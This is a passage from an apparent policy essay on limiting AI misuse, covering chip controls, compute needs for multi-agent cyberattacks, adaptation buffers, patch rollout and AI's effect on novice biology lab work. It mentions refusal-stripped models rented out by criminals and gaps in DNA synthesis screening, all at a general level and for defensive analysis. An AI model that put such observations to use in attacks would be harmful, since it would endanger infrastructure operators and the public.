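New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could make a chip shut down if it crossed a border without permission or missed a regular authorisation. The firmware could also restrict which other chips that chip connects to, or let it run models but not train them. Blocking training in this way could enforce a cap on training as well as a limit on access. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these measures to stop all smuggling.

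They think China might cooperate, for the same reason the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet collapse. Neither government gains if terrorists get the means to cause a catastrophe. But Beijing seems less likely to join a tracking system that Washington also uses to keep chips from Chinese companies.

The comparison between chips and uranium is strongest for countries that want to build their own frontier models. Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance, and conclude that chip controls substantially limit rogue actors. The comparison is weaker for people who download a trained model. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but they can use a model without repeating its training, so they benefit from chips that another organisation bought.

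Chip limits hold back a rival state directly, but they hold back most criminals only by delaying the trailing developers whose models those criminals use. A chip shortage could even encourage open release, since a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights and let others supply the hardware.

### Training a model and using one

A cap on training would not affect running a trained model, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 50 billion active parameters, one token takes about 10^11 FLOP and a million tokens take about 10^17, a billionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. One H100 at a tenth of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for those million tokens in about 17 minutes.

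Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the hardware has to hold all of a model's parameters even if only some are active at a time. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, would fill most of the memory of five H200s, which are about as fast as the H100 but have more memory.

An attack by many agents at once needs far more. Suppose that each agent produces 50 tokens per second with the same 50-billion-parameter model, and that the chips again reach a tenth of their peak speed:

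| Agents working at once | Tokens per second | Chips needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | A twentieth of one |
| 1,200 | 60,000 | 60 |
| 15,000 | 750,000 | 750 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 million | 50,000 |

The second row has about as many agents as OpenAI's July test. Besides the memory for the weights, each agent needs memory for its record of the task so far. If each record takes up 5 gigabytes, 1,200 agents need 6 terabytes, which is all the memory of about 43 H200s.

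At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 1,200 agents would cost $180 an hour, which an organised criminal group could afford. A million agents would cost $150,000 an hour and occupy one of the world's larger data centres, whose owner would want to know who the customer was. The need for compute can limit the scale of an attack, but it offers much less protection when one success is enough, as with a break-in at a power company or a workable plan for a pathogen.

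Cloud checks could help more against large attacks if they covered every customer who rents many chips. The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so an American criminal could rent 1,000 H100s without triggering it. A provider would also have trouble telling an attack from ordinary business unless it inspected what its customers were running, which few companies would accept.

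### How long the limits last

Better algorithms can make up for missing chips. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weakened version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes the savings to methods that use memory more efficiently, activate only part of the model for each token and do some arithmetic at lower precision.

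But these methods work best at large scale, as Josephson argues most major advances have. Engineers who tested a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention on small models in 2019 saw little benefit, and it became important only as models grew. Josephson's team tried several known improvements on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size had a combined effect about equal to a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The team estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain, but only at large scale. A developer without many chips would struggle to discover or use such advances.

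The experiments were small and left out reinforcement learning. Josephson discusses researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get. If this is right, chip controls slow followers by more than the loss of raw computing power suggests. They still don't stop a capable follower from publishing what it learns, as DeepSeek did with V3.

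*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, raises a longer-term doubt. It argues that models with small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones, because additional compute brings diminishing returns. A model's prediction error falls towards a floor as its training compute grows. Suppose every hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance to the floor, and the leader always has 100 times the follower's compute. If the follower is 0.4 above the floor, the leader is 0.2 above it. After both scale up a hundredfold, they are 0.2 and 0.1 above it, so the gap between them has halved from 0.2 to 0.1. Even a leader with unlimited compute could not get below the floor, so its advantage can never exceed the follower's distance from the floor, which shrinks as the follower's compute grows.

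Small differences in error can still matter over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% succeeds 90% of the time. The argument is also about predicting a fixed kind of text, so gains from reinforcement learning may not follow the same curve. The dispute matters more for competition between countries than for misuse, because an attacker does not need to match the most capable models.

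Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Judging by its chip-hours, V3 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the EU's threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover a growing number of ordinary developers.

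Limits on individual chips have a similar problem, because consumer hardware keeps improving. The Senate text of the AI OVERWATCH Act covers chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, exceeds that. The House bill excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, which spares gamers from export licensing but also leaves out the hardware people use to run small models at home.

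## Reducing harm from capabilities that are already widespread

Someone who has copied an open-weight model onto a rented server can keep using it without a newer model, an account with the developer or a shipment of chips. If every frontier company stopped training, or if rules on access to the next model were tightened, GLM-5.3 would remain as good at building exploits as it was when Z.ai published it. Once a capability is widely available, W has passed, and the only date that can still be changed is D, the month in which adequate defences are in place.

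Governments can still make the copies harder to find and use. A website that hosts models can delete one, which stops people who would have tried it on a whim. Police can shut down a criminal service that rents out a model with its refusals removed, arrest the operators and perhaps identify customers from the records. For the largest models, it is probably most useful to intervene at hosting companies. Most people who want to use Kimi K3, for example, depend on a company to run it, and that company could filter requests and close accounts.

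These measures leave large gaps. People who already have the files can keep them and pass them on, as happened with the code for ARTEX. A new criminal service can start from the same weights as the old one, and a host in a permissive country has little reason to filter anything. If Epoch AI is right that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier within a year, users also won't depend on hosting companies for long.

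### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three types, based on when it acts. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use more difficult or less attractive, *defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* reduces the damage if an attempt succeeds.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Agreements between countries to track and prosecute such groups could deter some attempts. Better detection of intruders in the grid's control networks could also deter some, because the group would expect to fail. If the group attacks anyway, the grid's operators will be safer if they have used AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and if other companies have warned them about similar attacks. If the power still goes out, hospitals need backup generators, engineers need to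 have practised restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

Measures that are only partly effective can greatly reduce harm when combined. In a hypothetical case where avoidance prevents half of all attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from each success, the expected damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5% of what it would have been. This calculation assumes that each measure works equally well whatever happens to the others. A long power cut could break that assumption by exhausting the hospitals' fuel.

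Some adaptation happens without a plan, but it can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. More encouragingly, they note that two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

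Toner wants governments and companies to do this work during the "adaptation buffer", the period before a known capability reaches attackers. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the people who operate infrastructure, building new capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning for recovery across the whole economy. For biology, her suggestions include screening purchases, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She presents these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

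Toner contrasts the buffer with indefinite *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep a capability from spreading at all. She asks readers to imagine the amount of uranium needed for a bomb steadily shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the cost of a given AI capability fell, controls on it would become similarly invasive and less effective.

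In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a model usually lacks the context to recognise misuse. When a criminal uses AI for phishing, the plan is in the software that connects the steps, which the model has no access to. They therefore want to rely mainly on defences that act after the model has produced its output, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and operating systems that prevent unauthorised access.

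They call the general aim *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They think a society that relies on keeping models scarce is brittle, because one leak of weights or one cheaper training method could defeat the policy.

In May 2026 they returned to the subject in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which answers the journalist Derek Thompson's view that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They propose three tests for how extraordinary an intervention is:

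- whether it restricts something because of harm people expect rather than harm that has occurred;
- whether the restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- whether officials bypass the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification should be. The June order that shut down Fable 5 had all three. It anticipated misuse, it restricted Anthropic and its honest customers, and officials stretched export law to impose it within hours. A law that required testing before release would have only the first two features, as would a law that made DNA companies screen their orders. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening. They can defend it as a light burden, and they do say that an intervention is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative exists.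 But the example suggests that how burdensome a rule is and how good the alternatives are matter at least as much as the three features.

Toner accepts temporary restrictions as part of the strategy. She values the practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, and would lengthen that period with limited, targeted delays and better forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that nearly all nonproliferation measures reduce resilience, and they support open release partly because defenders need good models. In their 2026 essay, however, they accept that testing before release could give defenders time and that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run".

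They still worry that a temporary restriction won't stay temporary. If open-weight models are only months behind, a government that wants a longer delay must restrict open release, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Toner's idea of a buffer implies a stopping point, because a delay is worthwhile only while defenders are using it. A law could make that explicit by giving each restriction an end date and listing the defences it is meant to allow time for.

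### From a software flaw to an installed patch

To repair a software flaw, somebody must first find it and confirm that it is real, which AI has made much faster. The finder then tells the maintainer privately, and the maintainer writes a repair and checks that it doesn't break anything else. Project Glasswing showed how easily flaws can be found faster than maintainers can write and check repairs.

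When the maintainer publishes the patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which puts every owner who has not installed the patch in more danger. Phones and browsers often update themselves within days, but a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Some devices never get a patch because their manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting them.

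Suppose that 100,000 servers have a flaw, and that each month the owners of half the remaining vulnerable servers install the patch. After t months, the number still vulnerable is

100,000 × 0.5^t

| Months after the patch | Half install each month | 90% install each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 100 |
| 6 | About 1,560 | Almost none |

At the slower rate, it takes more than six months to protect 99% of the servers. A tool that finds the flaw a week sooner does little to shorten that delay, but automatic updates could remove most of it. The last few servers may also be the most important, because old equipment is common in hospitals and factories.

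Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about this race. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone can download them, they ended up helping defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the work. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools and found more potential problems in open-source software.

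The precedent supports optimism about finding flaws, but less optimism about the other stages. The agents in ARTEX can break into a company and copy its data, which a fuzzer does not do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that defenders often have to wait for a large organisation to adopt a new technology, while attackers do not. They also accept that earlier transitions went badly for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and want AI-assisted security testing to cover them as well as technology companies.

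### From biological information to an outbreak

A biological attack has several stages, most of them physical. The attacker needs information, then materials and equipment, then enough practical skill to make the pathogen, and finally a way to release it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence for each stage and concludes that AI helps mainly with the digital ones.

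AI can help substantially with biology tasks. In a 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. On a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Earlier studies of GPT-4 and similar models had found little or no significant benefit for people planning an attack. Much of this technology has already spread. A survey of AI tools for biology found that 61.5% of those it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

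The step from digital design to physical material is a much better place to intervene. Laboratories commonly order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer's identity and compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences. This *synthesis screening* works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. But it is far from complete. Providers' standards vary, researchers have shown that some dangerous orders can pass existing checks, and desktop machines that make DNA could let laboratories bypass outside companies. Companies can improve detection when researchers report a weakness, and have done so at least once. Chan and colleagues also recommend that providers share information and that screening be built into the desktop machines.

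Even an attacker with the right materials has to do the laboratory work. Much of that work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to write down. Researchers have directly tested how far AI can replace it.

### The trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus rather than a dangerous one. The AI models ran without their usual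 safety classifiers, so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

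The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

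Partial progress gives some support to that estimate. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of that group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, apparently because watching somebody do the work was better than reading instructions.

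The trial was probably easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But a committed attacker would probably use AI better than the participants did. They had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials exaggerate the barrier from tacit knowledge. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help, but *BioTIER* notes that these trials are slow, expensive and ethically constrained, so their results tend to describe an earlier generation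 of models.

Developers sometimes use quicker substitutes for laboratory trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is a strong conclusion for a trial with very few participants, one large outlier, no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

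### Does biology favour the attacker?

Heim and Pilz warned that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. The answer differs before and after a pathogen is released.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A model and rented computers | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Who can stop it beforehand | Mainly the target | Suppliers, laboratories and police |
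| How it grows | The attacker repeats it against other targets | A contagious pathogen spreads by itself |
| How defenders remove the weakness | Copy a patch to each computer | Develop, test and make a vaccine, then give it to each person |
| How far victims can recover | Often fully, if they have backups | The dead cannot recover |

Defenders have several chances to stop a biological attack before the pathogen is released, and most of them don't depend on which AI model the attacker uses. Defence is much harder after release. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited longer for a dose.

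*Disease surveillance*, such as routine testing of patients and sewage, can recover some of that time by detecting an outbreak early. If infections double every five days, they grow 64-fold in 30 days, so a health service that detects the outbreak 30 days sooner starts its response with about one sixty-fourth as many infections. It also needs treatments, which is why Toner wants some that work against many viruses, as well as factories that can quickly scale up production.

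Synthesis screening and limits on materials protect better against amateurs than against insiders. A lone novice faces every physical obstacle, while an organised group can pool its members' skills. An expert who already works in a suitable laboratory can bypass many of the checks on customers and materials. The expert may also gain more from a good model than a novice would, because an expert can tell when the model's advice is wrong.

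Many of these defences would be worth paying for without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restrictions on dangerous materials work against any bioterrorist, and that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics. The case for biological defences therefore depends less on the result of the next novice trial.

### Cooperation between the United States and China

Attackers can use a model from one country and a server in another to attack a target in a third. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits for risky model outputs, share information about people who try to misuse AI, and set up an emergency line. The line would help if a criminal group made an attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

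Common limits would apply mainly to new and hosted models, but sharing information about attackers and their methods is useful even when they use models they downloaded earlier. One government might notice a group testing an attack before the group targets the other country. The two countries have shared some information about terrorism, cybercrime and drugs before, though Chan describes that cooperation as limited.

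Official talks between the US and China have moved slowly. A first meeting in Geneva in May 2024 produced no substantive agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold new talks. DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models from hackers and criminal groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that after the September summit created a regular dialogue, Bessent said it could also cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

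Misuse was less prominent by November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent lists the aims of the talks in Shenzhen as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. The incident channel could still cover misuse. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says it might handle deliberate attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, adds that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report incidents. Officials might otherwise have no incidents to pass on.

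Safety arbitrage would also limit what an agreement between two governments could achieve, so Zheng Lefeng wants the United Nations to develop wider rules. Qi Haotian stresses that poorer countries face many of the same attacks with fewer investigators and regulators. Helping those countries would reduce harm there and give criminals fewer places to work from.

### Finishing six months earlier

In the base case of the timing model, the capability is widely available in month 18 and defences are ready in month 30. If defenders finish in month 24 instead:

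Unprotected period = 24 − 18 = 6 months

This halves the original 12 months. Defenders who need 18 months would have to start in month 6, half a year before the capability exists, or do the work in 12 months. More money, more staff and better tools might shorten the work.

Suppose a capability becomes public in month 18 and defenses against it will be ready in month 30, leaving 12 months unprotected. Delaying public availability by six months would halve that period, as would having the defenses ready six months sooner, but nobody can delay availability once the capability is public. In month 20, moving the defenses up to month 24 would still shorten the remaining unprotected period from ten months to four. If an open-weight model had made the capability public in month 12, the same six-month speedup would shorten the whole unprotected period from 18 months to 12.

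In the model, defences have no effect until they are complete, which understates what early work can achieve. If protection instead rises steadily from nothing in month 12 to complete coverage in month 30, two thirds of targets are unprotected in month 18, and that share falls to zero over the next 12 months. The total exposure is ½ × 12 × ⅔ = 4, equivalent to four months with nobody protected. If coverage is complete in month 24, half the targets are unprotected in month 18, and the exposure is ½ × 6 × ½ = 1.5. Under this assumption, finishing six months earlier removes more than 60% of the exposure, and protecting the most important targets first would reduce harm further.

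### When defences take years or never suffice

Some defences cannot be ready in 18 months, even with early warning. A country may need many years to replace the control systems in its power stations, and nobody knows whether a vaccine against a given new virus will work. If adequate defences take five years from the capability's first appearance, D is month 72, and society is unprotected for 54 months. Finishing six months earlier would shorten that period by only a ninth.

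The strongest case for limiting capability growth or access first is that some attacks could kill millions of people, so even a small chance of one during each unprotected year is a large risk to accept. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances quickly and several new threats arrive together. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain a few months at most, so governments will need the defences anyway. In the five-year example, a four-month delay in W would still leave 50 unprotected months.

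That reply is weaker when a restriction can last. A developer that never trains a model on the most dangerous virology, or keeps such a model on its own servers, may delay the capability for longer if few others are trying to build it. The same restraint would delay hacking capabilities much less, because many developers are improving them as they teach models to write code.
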